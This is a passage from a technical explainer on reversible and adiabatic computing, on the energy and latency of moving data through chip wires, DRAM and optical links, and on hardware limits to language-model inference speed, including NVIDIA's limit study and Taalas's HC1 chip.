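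The Fredkin gate, which is also reversible, swaps its second and third bits if the first is 1, so it never changes the number of 1s. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a reversible computer made of billiard balls on a frictionless table, where collisions would perform the logic without a power supply. Earley (2020), in *Engines of Parsimony*, quotes Bennett's objection that the changing gravity of turbulent gas around nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. A real machine therefore has to use some energy to keep its parts on course, even if its logic erases nothing.

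### Bennett's method

A Toffoli gate that computes a AND b also outputs a and b, which the program may no longer need. Over a long calculation these leftovers fill the memory, so Landauer concluded that reversible computing would be impractical. About a decade later, Bennett found a way to clear the leftovers without erasing anything. The machine computes the answer while keeping a record of everything it would normally discard, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the record to its original blank state.

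Suppose a circuit has to check whether four bits are all 1. An ordinary circuit uses three AND gates, while a reversible one uses five Toffoli gates. The first gate writes the AND of the first two bits to a blank bit, the second writes the AND of the last two to another blank bit, and the third combines these results to write the answer. The circuit then repeats the first two gates, which resets both temporary bits to 0 for reuse and leaves only the input and the answer.

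In the simplest version of Bennett's method, running a program of T steps takes about 2T steps plus the time to copy the answer. The record may need up to T entries.

Bennett later found a version that needs less memory. The machine saves its complete state at checkpoints and clears the record between them. It must clear each checkpoint too, by repeating the steps that led to it. Doubling the length of a calculation therefore takes three runs of the original length: one to the midpoint, one from there to the end, and one to clear the midpoint. After n doublings, the machine has made 3^n short runs instead of 2^n, and has stored at most n + 1 checkpoints at any one time.

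With ten doublings, the million steps divide into 1,024 segments of just under 1,000 steps each. The record shrinks to about 1,000 entries, plus 11 checkpoints. But the machine must make 59,049 short runs, each forwards and then backwards, which takes about 115 million steps in total.

### Charging a wire gradually

An ordinary gate loses ½CV² of energy when it charges a wire of capacitance C, because it applies the full supply voltage V at once and so drives current through a resistance with a large voltage across it. An adiabatic circuit loses less energy by raising the supply voltage gradually, which keeps the voltage across the resistance small.

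If the voltage rises steadily over a time T much longer than RC, the current is about CV/T. A current I heats a resistance at a rate of I²R, so the total loss is

(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T)CV².

With RC at 10 picoseconds and T at 1 nanosecond, the loss is 1% of CV², or 2% of the loss from abrupt charging. When the supply voltage falls, the charge flows back with an equally small loss. A resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, can store the returned energy for the next cycle.

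To recover the charge, the gate has to connect the wire to a supply at the same voltage. That voltage depends on which bit the wire holds, which the circuit determines from the original inputs. If the circuit has lost them, it can only force the wire to a fixed voltage and waste the charge. According to *RENESIS* (2026), discarding information in such a circuit dissipates energy on the scale of switching, far above the Landauer limit.

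### Slower devices in larger numbers

Doubling the charging time halves the energy lost per operation. Each device also performs half as many operations per second, so its power falls to a quarter. Two half-speed chips can therefore match the throughput of one full-speed chip on half the power. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley as saying that halving the clock rate reduces energy by a factor of four, which is correct for power but not for energy per operation.

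To perform ten times as many operations per second on the same power, a reversible machine must use a tenth of the energy per operation, which requires running each device at a tenth of the speed. The machine therefore needs 100 times as many devices. The speedup applies only to tasks that can be divided among the devices, and any sequence of dependent steps takes ten times as long.

### Why size favours reversible machines

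Heat has to leave a computer through its surface. If every operation releases the same amount of heat, the total rate of operations can grow only in proportion to the surface area. In a large enough irreversible computer, most of the interior would have to stay idle or serve as storage.

A reversible computer can use its whole volume V by running each device more slowly. If each device performs r operations per second, its power is proportional to r², so the total heat is proportional to Vr². Setting this equal to the heat the surface can remove gives r ∝ √(A/V), and the total rate is

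Vr ∝ √(AV).

For a spherical computer of radius R, the rate of reversible operations grows as R^2.5 and the rate of irreversible operations as R². Making the sphere 100 times as wide allows 100,000 times as many reversible operations per second, but only 10,000 times as many irreversible ones. Michael Frank found this scaling earlier, and Earley showed that neither classical nor quantum machines can do better under fairly general assumptions. At astronomical sizes, where gravity slows the machine's signals and can collapse it, the advantage shrinks and eventually disappears.

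The argument holds only if the heat per operation keeps falling as devices slow down, and if cooling or power delivery limits the machine rather than the price of devices. A quantum machine must also correct errors so often that they have barely begun to develop; otherwise, its computing rate grows only with area.

The machine must also have depth. A single flat layer of devices gains nothing from this scaling as it gets wider, because its area and volume grow together. But 100 such layers stacked behind the same cooled surface could each run at a tenth of a single layer's speed, and together would perform ten times as many operations per second.

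Earley counts changes of state, not useful results. If Bennett's method makes a program take five times as many steps, a reversible machine produces results faster than an irreversible one only when it is large enough to change state more than five times as fast. Coordination between parallel parts and access to shared memory add further overhead, which Earley treats separately.

### Superconducting circuits

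Superconducting circuits have come closest to computing with negligible heat. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, built a ring of 256 Josephson junctions, which are weak links between superconductors. Each bit was a vortex of current carrying one quantum of magnetic flux, and a small bias current pushed the vortices around the ring. With more than nine vortices in the ring, their mutual repulsion helped them past small irregularities, so they could move at a current low enough to keep energy dissipation below Landauer's limit.

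Moving a bit past one junction released less than k_B T ln 2 at speeds up to about 1.4 billion laps of the ring per second, or 0.7 nanoseconds per lap. At that top speed, a vortex passes a junction every 2.7 picoseconds, so fast devices can sometimes release little heat. But this ring only moves data and performs no logic. Tolpygo and colleagues included devices intended for reversible logic in a second ring, and the minimum loss rose to about 16 times k_B T ln 2. They attribute the increase to energy barriers between the ring's two kinds of section.

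Other groups have built superconducting circuits that do perform logic. *Characterization of Adiabatic Quantum-Flux-Parametrons in the MIT LL SFQ5ee+ Process* (2024) cites an eight-bit adder that lost 24 k_B T per junction and a microprocessor called MANA whose devices use 1.4 × 10^-21 joules per operation. The adder's loss per junction is about 35 times the Landauer limit at its operating temperature. Both circuits switch gradually, which does not by itself make their logic reversible.

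Tolpygo and colleagues calculated the ring's loss from its own current and voltage, which leaves out refrigeration. At 4.2 kelvin, even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move each joule of heat to a room at 300 kelvin, and real ones need more. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the physical minimum energy to flip. Cooling it to −269 °C also takes energy, which considerably reduces its claimed million-fold advantage over current chips.

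### Reversible chips in silicon

Adiabatic CMOS works at room temperature and uses ordinary transistors. Engineers have built such circuits since the 1990s, when Frank worked on test systems at MIT. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2023) reports that simulations of one 0.35-micrometre design suggested a tenfold energy saving at clock speeds of only about 10 megahertz. The main commercial obstacle was the power supply that generates the rising and falling voltage, because it could waste the energy that the logic returned.

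Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley co-founded and where Frank now works, built a chip called Ice River that combines reversible logic with an on-board resonant power supply. Frank says it is the first chip to do so. In an August 2025 test, it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip performing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

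Vaire measures performance by a recovery factor, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy the system loses. An ordinary chip has a factor of 1, and a factor of 2 means half the energy is recovered. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises an EE Times report, reports factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at a data frequency of 500 megahertz. Vaire's simulations had predicted a factor of 2.

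The adder's 1.41 means a saving of 29%, which agrees with Science News. According to Quantum Zeitgeist, engineers compared the power lost in the resonator with the power lost in a conventional driver, so the figures appear to include the supply. However, this account is second-hand and dates the announcement to March 2025, before the August test. In May 2025, Vaire was claiming that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but Kahn (2025) noted in Fortune that nobody had independently verified the results.

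A gain of 1.41 is about one year of ordinary progress for leading AI chips, which improve by 40% a year. Ice River's adder still lost 71% of its energy, compared with 2% in the idealised example of gradual charging. But its engineers had concentrated on the resonator. Earley told eeNews Europe that they had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. In late 2026 the news on Vaire's website did not mention a second chip, and t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026) said that further demonstrators were still needed.

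### Leakage, supplies and cost

Slowing down a transistor gives it more time to leak. If the leakage power is P, the loss during one charging step is roughly

(RC/T)CV² + PT.

The first term falls with T and the second rises, so the total loss is lowest at an intermediate charging time. For a switching energy CV² of 10^-16 joules and an RC of 10 picoseconds, the older, leakier transistors that Ho and colleagues describe have a minimum loss of about a tenth of the loss from abrupt charging, at a charging time of 0.4 nanoseconds. With their measured FinFET leakage, the minimum is about 1/2,200 of the abrupt-charging loss, at 90 nanoseconds. Leakage was therefore a much stronger objection to earlier adiabatic chips, although these figures count only one leaking transistor per wire. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) gives a general bound on energy recovery that, like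 this minimum loss, depends on the square root of a ratio of two times, and traces the idea to lectures by Richard Feynman in the early 1980s.

The supply is harder to improve. A resonator's quality factor, Q, is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle. If all of the circulating energy does useful work in the logic, recovering 98% of it requires a Q of at least 314 for the complete circuit. Ice River's best result, 1.77, corresponds to a Q of about 11. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) proposes a circuit that recycles 29/30 of its energy, including losses in the drive resistors, which is equivalent to a Q of about 190. That result appears to come from simulation.

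Reversible circuits also take more space, because they need extra wires, temporary bits and gates for running backwards. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* describes "slightly more silicon area" and a lower maximum frequency. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that designers could pack the cooler chips more closely to make up for their low speed, but at a higher cost.

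Supporters reply that AI already spreads its work over many processors. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that if slow chips need less cooling, packing them closer together can shorten the distance data travels.

At the prices in Ho and colleagues' paper, however, replacing one chip with two half-speed ones would cost far more than it saved. If a reversible chip cost as much as an H100, the second chip would add $30,000 and save $1,500 of electricity over five years. The replacement makes more sense if a data centre cannot get more power or if chips become much cheaper.

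Ordinary chips can also save energy by slowing down. Halving the clock rate of the earlier 400-watt processor cut its energy per operation by 36%, because it could then run at a lower voltage. An adiabatic circuit would ideally save 50%. Its advantage grows at lower speeds, because an ordinary chip eventually reaches its minimum voltage, while an adiabatic circuit can keep saving energy until leakage accounts for most of its energy use.

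## Moving data inside a computer

Light travels 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100 running at 1.83 gigahertz. The chip's main die is about 2.9 centimetres across, so light could cross it in a tenth of a nanosecond, less than a fifth of a cycle. An electrical signal on a typical chip wire takes several cycles to go the same distance, and a number from external memory takes tens of nanoseconds to arrive. Moving a number can also use hundreds of times as much energy as calculating with it.

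### Why signals on a chip are slower than light

The insulation around a chip's wires slows an electrical wave to about half the speed of light in a vacuum. Signals in most chip wires travel much slower than this because the wires are thin and have high resistance. The voltage at the far end changes only after enough charge has flowed in to fill the wire's capacitance, and the charge for the far end has to pass through the whole length of the wire.

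A wire twice as long has twice the resistance and twice the capacitance, so it takes four times as long to charge. *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007) gives the delay as

t = rcL²/2,

where r and c are the resistance and capacitance per unit length and L is the length. A copper wire 0.2 micrometres wide and thick has a resistance of about 500 ohms per millimetre and a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre. A signal takes 50 picoseconds to travel one millimetre along it, but 5 nanoseconds, or nine H100 clock cycles, to travel ten.

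Engineers keep delay from growing with the square of a wire's length by dividing the wire into segments and placing a repeater, usually an inverter, between them. Each repeater drives the next segment at full strength, so the delay grows only in proportion to the length. The delay is shortest when a signal takes as long to cross each segment as to pass through its repeater. If a repeater takes 20 picoseconds, the best segment length is 0.63 millimetres, and a signal crosses the ten-millimetre wire in about 0.63 nanoseconds instead of 5.

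Repeaters use energy and chip area. In *The Future of Wires* (2001), Ho, Mai and Horowitz calculated that the fastest arrangement needs repeaters with 60% as much gate capacitance as the wire. Smaller repeaters placed further apart reduce the total capacitance by 30% and slow the signal by only 13%. According to *Beyond-CMOS Device Benchmarking for Boolean and Non-Boolean Logic Applications* (2017), repeaters for long wires may take up more than half of a chip's logic cells.

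Smaller transistors make gates faster but do not reduce wire delay. If a wire shrinks by the same factor in every dimension, its resistance rises and its capacitance falls by that factor, so its delay stays the same. A wire that crosses the whole chip gets thinner but not shorter, so its delay rises. Horowitz (2000) estimated that the delay of such wires relative to gate delay doubled with each generation.

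Published delays for wires with repeaters vary by more than a factor of two. Semiconductor Digest gives 1.35 nanoseconds for 20 millimetres in a 180-nanometre process, or 68 picoseconds per millimetre. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) estimates 155 picoseconds per millimetre for a 28-nanometre process. At these rates, a signal would take 1.9 to 4.4 nanoseconds to cross a die the size of the H100's, or roughly four to eight clock cycles. Light in a vacuum travels 20 to 46 times as fast.

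Much of this gap exists because designers choose thin wires to fit more of them on a chip. Semiconductor Digest argues that purely electrical signals on a silicon chip could travel at close to the speed of light. Wide wires with low resistance make this possible.

Slow wires do not have to slow the clock. Ho, Mai and Horowitz pointed out that most wires connect nearby gates and get shorter as the gates shrink. For longer wires, designers can let a signal take several cycles to arrive and divide the chip into blocks that seldom need to wait for one another.

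### What happens during a memory read

A processor keeps recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. Most of the rest is in DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor. The capacitors form a grid of rows and columns, and a wire called a bitline runs along each column.

When the processor needs a number that is not in its caches, its memory controller sends the address to the DRAM chip. If a different row is open, the chip first closes it and resets the bitlines to a middle voltage. It then opens the correct row, which connects every capacitor in that row to its bitline. Each capacitor slightly raises or lowers its bitline's voltage, and an amplifier turns this change into a clear 0 or 1. The chip then selects the requested columns and sends their bits to the processor.

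The 2013 memory modules in *Understanding and Improving the Latency of DRAM-Based Memory Systems* (2017) allow 13 nanoseconds to close a row and another 13 to open one. Selecting the columns typically takes about another 13, so the read takes roughly 40 nanoseconds, or more than 70 H100 clock cycles, not counting the trip to the processor or any wait behind other requests. Reading also drains the capacitors, so the amplifiers have to recharge them. A row must therefore stay open for at least 35 nanoseconds, and the same part of the chip can open a new row only every 48 nanoseconds.

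Light travels 12 metres in 40 nanoseconds, so distance explains little of a 40-nanosecond DRAM access. Most of the delay comes from the bitlines, the wires that connect the capacitors storing the data to the amplifiers that read them. A longer bitline lets one amplifier serve more capacitors, which makes memory cheaper, but its added resistance and capacitance make access slower. According to *Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation* (2023), manufacturers have typically used improvements in their technology to increase capacity rather than reduce latency.

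As a result, latency has improved slowly. *Tiered-Latency DRAM* (2018) reports that over 11 years the cost of a bit of DRAM fell by a factor of 16, while two of the main delays fell by only 26% and 31%. *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* (2024) found that typical delays fell by about 3% a year between 1970 and 2000, but by 0.8% to 1.5% a year between 2000 and 2015.

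### Bandwidth and arithmetic

Memory bandwidth has grown much faster than latency has fallen, because manufacturers can add more connections and design memory so that many parts can be read at once. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of DRAM dies placed right beside the processor. The bandwidth of one stack rose from 128 gigabytes per second in 2013 to 2,048 in 2026, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026).

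Arithmetic rates have grown even faster. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that over 20 years the peak arithmetic rate of server hardware rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold. The table shows these and other trends as growth every two years.

| Quantity | Period | Growth every two years |
|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic of server hardware (Gholami and colleagues) | 20 years | × 3.0 |
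| 64-bit arithmetic of NVIDIA GPUs (Ma and Patterson) | 2012–2022 | × 2.4 |
| Memory bandwidth of NVIDIA GPUs (Ma and Patterson) | 2012–2022 | × 1.8 |
| DRAM bandwidth (Gholami and colleagues) | 20 years | × 1.6 |
| Bandwidth of one HBM stack (Ma and Patterson) | 2013–2026 | × 1.5 |
| Bandwidth of links between chips (Gholami and colleagues) | 20 years | × 1.4 |
| Speed of the steps in a DRAM read | 2000–2015 | × 1.02 to 1.03 |

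*Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) reports a wider gap over the last ten years. GPU arithmetic throughput grew 2,358-fold, while the bandwidth of NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs, grew 22-fold. The arithmetic figure probably includes gains from the move to lower precision. The slides come from Lightmatter, which sells optical links.

At equal precision, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth has recently stopped growing. Rubin performs four times as many FP16 operations per second as the H100, and its memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second is at least 4.7 times as high, since the H100's five memory stacks could provide at most 4.1. The imbalance grew only because chips moved to four-bit arithmetic. Rubin can perform about 420 FP16 operations for every 16-bit number its memory can deliver, but about 910 FP4 operations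 for every four-bit number.

### Why a larger memory takes longer to reach

Every bit takes up some space, so a larger memory has to put some of its bits further away. On a flat surface, N bits cover an area proportional to N, and the distance to the furthest one is proportional to √N. Signals have a maximum speed, so the access time must grow at least as fast as √N, or at least as fast as the cube root of N if the bits fill a volume. Better technology can make each bit smaller or each signal faster, but cannot change these exponents.

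Suppose each bit occupies a square 50 nanometres wide. One megabyte then fits in a square 0.14 millimetres wide, and a signal at 155 picoseconds per millimetre can cross it and return in 0.04 nanoseconds. Rubin's 288 gigabytes would need a square 7.6 centimetres wide, and the round trip would take about 24 nanoseconds. Stacking the bits in 16 layers would make the square a quarter as wide and cut the round trip to about 6 nanoseconds.

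Light could make the round trip across the single-layer version in half a nanosecond. A 40-nanosecond DRAM read takes about 80 times as long, so latency could fall considerably before reaching the physical limit, but this would require shorter bitlines and faster wires.

Computers have several levels of memory for the same reason. A very large memory cannot be as quick to reach as a small one, so designers put a small memory next to the arithmetic units and try to keep the most useful data there.

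### The energy of moving a bit

The energy to send a bit along a wire depends on the wire's capacitance and therefore on its length. Each change in the wire's voltage loses ½CV². In random data, each bit differs from the one before it half the time, so the average loss is ¼CV² per bit. A wire across the H100's die has a capacitance of about 5.7 picofarads, so at 0.7 volts it takes an average of 0.7 picojoules to send a bit.

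In their estimate of the limits of CMOS efficiency, Ho and colleagues list a similar figure of 0.6 picojoules (600 femtojoules) for carrying a bit across a chip. They give about 0.15 picojoules for an FP16 operation and 5 picojoules for reading a bit from DRAM. Fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM therefore takes 80 picojoules, as much as about 530 FP16 operations. Even moving it across the chip takes as much energy as 64 operations.

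According to a 2015 article in IEEE Solid-State Circuits Magazine, memory access takes a lot of energy because data must be carried between the memory cells and the outside. The cells and their amplifiers take little more energy to switch than logic circuits do.

More recent figures vary with the type of memory and the distance. The memory figures below are the power in Ma and Patterson's approximate comparison divided by the bandwidth. The cable figures come from the Hot Chips conference tutorial *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), and the short link is an NVIDIA test circuit that Nishi, Poulton and colleagues (2023) describe.

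| Path | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|
| Short link, 1.2 millimetres | 0.19 |
| Across a chip | 0.6 |
| HBM4 stack | 3 |
| LPDDR5 (low-power DRAM) | 7 |
| DDR5 (standard server DRAM) | 29 |
| Plain copper cable, about 1 metre | 5 |
| Copper cable with amplifying chips, under 5 metres | 23 |
| Optical link built into the chip package, 30 to 50 metres | 5 to 10 |

With HBM4, fetching a 16-bit number takes about 49 picojoules, the energy of 330 FP16 operations at 0.15 picojoules each. Fetching a four-bit number takes 12 picojoules, about 185 times the 0.066 picojoules that Rubin uses per FP4 operation. Reading memory at Rubin's full 19.2 terabytes per second would take about 470 watts, a fifth of the GPU's unofficial power figure of 2.3 kilowatts.

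Physics does not require most of this energy. Five picojoules is about 1.7 billion times the Landauer limit at room temperature. Tolpygo and colleagues' superconducting ring moved bits between neighbouring junctions using less energy than the Landauer limit at the ring's operating temperature.

### How much data a calculation has to move

A program can save time and energy by using each number many times while it is in fast memory. Hong and Kung proved limits on this reuse for several calculations, including matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in language models.

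*Spectral Lower Bounds on the I/O Complexity of Computation Graphs* (2019) describes a pebble game that represents a calculation. A red pebble on a number means it is in fast memory, and a blue pebble means it is in slow memory. The player has a limited supply of red pebbles and an unlimited supply of blue ones, and can calculate a new number only if all its inputs have red pebbles. The aim is to finish the calculation with as few transfers between the two memories as possible.

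Multiplying two n × n matrices by the standard method takes n³ multiplications. If fast memory holds M numbers, Hong and Kung's result is that the machine must transfer on the order of

n³/√M

numbers, whatever order it works in.

A later geometric proof shows where the square root comes from. Each multiplication combines one entry of matrix A with one of matrix B and adds the result to one entry of the answer, C. If the n³ multiplications are represented as small cubes that make up one large cube, the shadows of a small cube on three faces of the large one mark the three entries it uses. By a theorem of Loomis and Whitney, a group of cubes whose shadow covers at most s squares on each face contains at most s^1.5 cubes.

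We can divide the work into periods of M transfers each. In one period, the machine can use at most 2M entries of each matrix, because M can already be in fast memory and M more can move in or out. It can therefore perform at most (2M)^1.5 multiplications per period. The whole calculation needs about n³/(2M)^1.5 periods, and so at least about n³/(2√2 √M) transfers.

*Red-blue pebbling revisited* (2019) cites a stricter bound by Smith and van de Geijn, which for square matrices is 2n³/√M − 2M. A simple method comes close to this bound. The machine keeps a square block of C, about √M entries wide, in fast memory. It then repeatedly loads √M entries from a column of A and √M from a row of B, and multiplies each entry from A by each entry from B. Each load of 2√M numbers is enough for M multiplications.

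For n = 10,000 and a fast memory that holds a million numbers, the stricter bound is about 2 billion transfers, compared with 2 trillion if the machine fetched both inputs for every multiplication. At 16 bits per number, the 2 billion transfers total 4 gigabytes, which Rubin's memory can deliver in 0.2 milliseconds. The 2 trillion FLOP take 0.5 milliseconds at Rubin's peak FP16 rate, so the arithmetic units need not be idle. If fast memory held only 10,000 numbers, the transfers would take 2.1 milliseconds and the arithmetic units would be idle about three quarters of the time.

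For large matrices, a modest amount of fast memory is enough. A computer can do at best about √M FLOP per transfer, so matching Rubin's 910 FP4 operations per number requires fast memory that holds M ≈ 830,000 numbers, or only 0.4 megabytes. But halving the transfers takes four times as much fast memory. If arithmetic speed grows threefold every two years and bandwidth 1.6-fold, as in Gholami and colleagues' long-term trend, M has to grow 3.5-fold every two years.

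Multiplying an n × n matrix by a single list of n numbers uses each matrix entry only once, for two FLOP, so memory bandwidth sets the speed unless the whole matrix fits in fast memory. Generating text for one user consists mostly of such multiplications.

Sometimes it is more efficient to recalculate a number than to store it. Gholami and colleagues describe a way of training neural networks that stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest. It can reduce the memory needed by up to a factor of five, with about 20% more arithmetic.

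### Stacked memory

Stacking memory dies shortens the wires and makes room for many more of them. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections and uses about a tenth of the energy per bit of a standard DDR5 module. Stacking hardly reduces latency, because the dies still have to open rows and charge bitlines. Ma and Patterson give the same latency range, 10 to 100 nanoseconds, for both types of memory.

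The next step is to put logic directly beneath the memory, in the bottom die of an HBM stack. Ma and Patterson of Google estimate that this would cut power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth, which implies 1 to 1.5 picojoules per bit. Custom designs with denser vertical connections could also raise the bandwidth. The main obstacle is heat, because a stack has little surface area for its volume. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly at a low voltage, which suits work whose speed is limited by memory.

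Price is another obstacle. Reportedly, HBM became 35% more expensive per gigabyte between 2023 and 2025, while standard DRAM became cheaper until prices for all memory jumped in 2026.

High-bandwidth flash is a proposed stack of the chips used for permanent storage. One stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, with similar read bandwidth. But each read takes microseconds, repeated writing wears flash out, and a stack could use up to 80 watts, twice as much as HBM. *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference* (2026) warns that this power could cause heat problems. The extra capacity could still reduce communication between chips, because a large model would fit on fewer of them.

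### Computing inside memory

Arithmetic circuits inside the memory die reduce the number of bits that have to leave it. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt. Some experiments compute with the DRAM cells themselves by letting the charge of several cells mix on a bitline. *Rethinking the Producer-Consumer Relationship in Modern DRAM-Based Systems* cites a result in which adding lists of eight-bit numbers this way took 9.3 times less energy than adding them in a processor, mainly because the data stayed in the memory.

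The saving disappears if the calculation needs data from elsewhere. Each group of circuits has direct access to only 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers have to divide a model into many small pieces that rarely exchange data. Manufacturing processes designed for DRAM also produce slower logic that uses more power. For data centres, Ma and Patterson therefore prefer separate logic dies close to the memory. These offer only 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt, but each can work on 16 to 32 gigabytes. They consider computing inside memory more plausible for phones, which run smaller models.

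### Optical links

The energy needed to send a bit along an electrical wire grows with distance. An optical link avoids most of that growth but uses a fixed amount of energy to convert the signal to light and back. Within a chip, the conversion uses more energy than the link saves. An ordinary chip wire uses about 0.2 picojoules per bit per centimetre, so an optical link that uses 5 picojoules per bit would save energy only beyond about 24 centimetres, many times the width of a die.

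Between racks, optical links have the advantage over copper. The Hot Chips tutorial gives 5 to 10 picojoules per bit for optical links built into the chip package, with a range of 30 to 50 metres. A plain copper cable uses about 5 picojoules per bit but reaches only about a metre, and one with amplifying chips uses 23 picojoules per bit and reaches less than five metres. The tutorial advised using plain copper wherever possible. As of August 2025, nobody had deployed the built-in optical links on a large scale.

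Optical links do little to reduce latency. Light in a fibre takes about 5 nanoseconds per metre, so a 30-metre link adds 150 nanoseconds each way, several times as long as a DRAM read. The main benefit of optical links is that they let many more chips exchange data at high bandwidth.

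## How fast a language model can run and be trained

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory and pass intermediate results between chips, and the time this takes usually limits the speed for a single user. Training avoids the wait between tokens, but each update to the weights still has to wait for the previous one.

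### Why tokens come one after another

A language model takes all of the text so far as input and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The next calculation cannot begin until the software has drawn this token, because the token is part of its input. A user's prompt is quicker to process because all of its tokens are available at the start, so the hardware can work on them in parallel.

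A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before. A layer consists mainly of matrices of weights, which the hardware multiplies by a list of numbers representing the current token. This multiplication uses each weight only once, and the weights of a large model do not fit in a GPU's fast on-chip memory, so the GPU has to read them from DRAM again for every token.

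A model with 70 billion eight-bit weights occupies 70 gigabytes. Reading them from Rubin's memory takes 3.6 milliseconds, which limits one user to about 270 tokens per second. The arithmetic for each token would take 8 microseconds at Rubin's peak FP8 rate, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators fill this idle time by serving many users at once, since the hardware can read the weights once and produce a token for each user. But it also keeps a cache of intermediate results for each user's earlier tokens, and it has to read every cache separately.

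### NVIDIA's limit study

In a study for NVIDIA, Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, calculated how fast a group of chips could generate text if software and memory worked almost perfectly. Their formula is

time per token = max(arithmetic time, memory time) + synchronisation time.

A chip can fetch the next weights while it calculates with the current ones, so only the longer of the fetching and calculation times counts. Synchronisation time is added to this because the chips have to wait for it.

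Spreading a model over more chips speeds up memory reads, since each chip reads only its own share of every layer. But each chip then has only part of each result, so the chips must exchange and combine these parts before they can continue. The study assumes three exchanges per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a large group of chips and 0.2 microseconds in a group of fewer than 16.

One of the study's examples is Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion weights in 126 layers. At eight bits per weight, 128 chips that each read 4 terabytes per second need 0.79 milliseconds to read the whole model. The arithmetic takes less than 0.003 milliseconds, which is negligible. The exchanges take 126 × 3 × 1.5 microseconds, or 0.57 milliseconds. Each token therefore takes 1.36 milliseconds, which gives about 735 tokens per second.

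Davies and colleagues give 776 tokens per second with a context (the text so far) of 4,000 tokens and 743 with 128,000. They appear to count gigabytes and terabytes in powers of two, which explains the small difference. With eight chips, the speed at the shorter context is 86 tokens per second, so using 16 times as many makes the model nine times as fast.

The table applies the formula to the same model with faster memory and faster exchanges. Every row after the first is a calculation for a system that no one has built.

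| 128 chips running Llama 3 405B | Reading weights | Exchanges | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 terabytes per second per chip | 0.79 ms | 0.57 ms | 735 |
| Rubin's 19.2 terabytes per second | 0.16 ms | 0.57 ms | 1,370 |
| Unlimited bandwidth | 0 | 0.57 ms | 1,760 |
| Unlimited bandwidth, 10-nanosecond exchanges | 0 | 0.004 ms | 260,000 |

Light takes 10 nanoseconds to travel through two metres of fibre, so the last row is an idealised ceiling for chips that far apart. It is about 350 times the speed in the first row, but it leaves out the arithmetic, which would take these 128 chips another 2.8 microseconds per token and reduce the speed to about 150,000 tokens per second. A real exchange also passes through circuits at both ends of the fibre, and often through several chips in turn.

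The formula gives an upper limit, and real systems can fall well short of it. Davies and colleagues tested one multiplication from the 405-billion-parameter model on an H100. The formula predicted 146 microseconds, but the operation took 736, mainly because each program took time to start on the GPU and the GPU did not fetch data early enough. In a detailed simulation of a commercial chip, three models also reached only 44% to 64% of their predicted speeds. *LIMINAL* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), another version of the study, reports a mean error of only 7.6% for language models on existing hardware.

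The study's limit of 661 tokens per second for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 may be too low. In most of the model's layers, each token uses only 9 of 257 groups of weights, known as experts, but the formula assumes that every token requires reading all of them. If the chosen experts were on only a few of the chips, however, reading fewer weights would increase speed by less than the reduction in reading suggests.

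Serving each user faster lowers a system's total output and energy efficiency. Davies and colleagues find that the same 128 chips could run the 405-billion-parameter model at a total of 337,000 tokens per second if about 12,000 users shared it, but each user would receive only 28 tokens per second. With a 70-billion-parameter model and a short context, lowering each user's speed by just 7%, from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second, allows nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

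### Can hardware alone reach 10,000 tokens per second?

Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware could easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second per user, but that reaching 10,000 would take smaller models, shorter contexts or other algorithmic advances. In February 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas announced a chip that it says generates 17,000 tokens per second per user.

The chip, HC1, runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Taalas builds the weights into the circuit, so storage and arithmetic share one die and the chip needs no external memory. According to Taalas, the die measures 815 square millimetres and has 53 billion transistors, fewer than seven per weight. The whole model fits on one chip, so it also doesn't need to exchange data with other chips.

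At 17,000 tokens per second, each token takes 59 microseconds. A conventional chip would have to read 136 terabytes per second to load 8 billion eight-bit weights for each token, about seven times Rubin's memory bandwidth.

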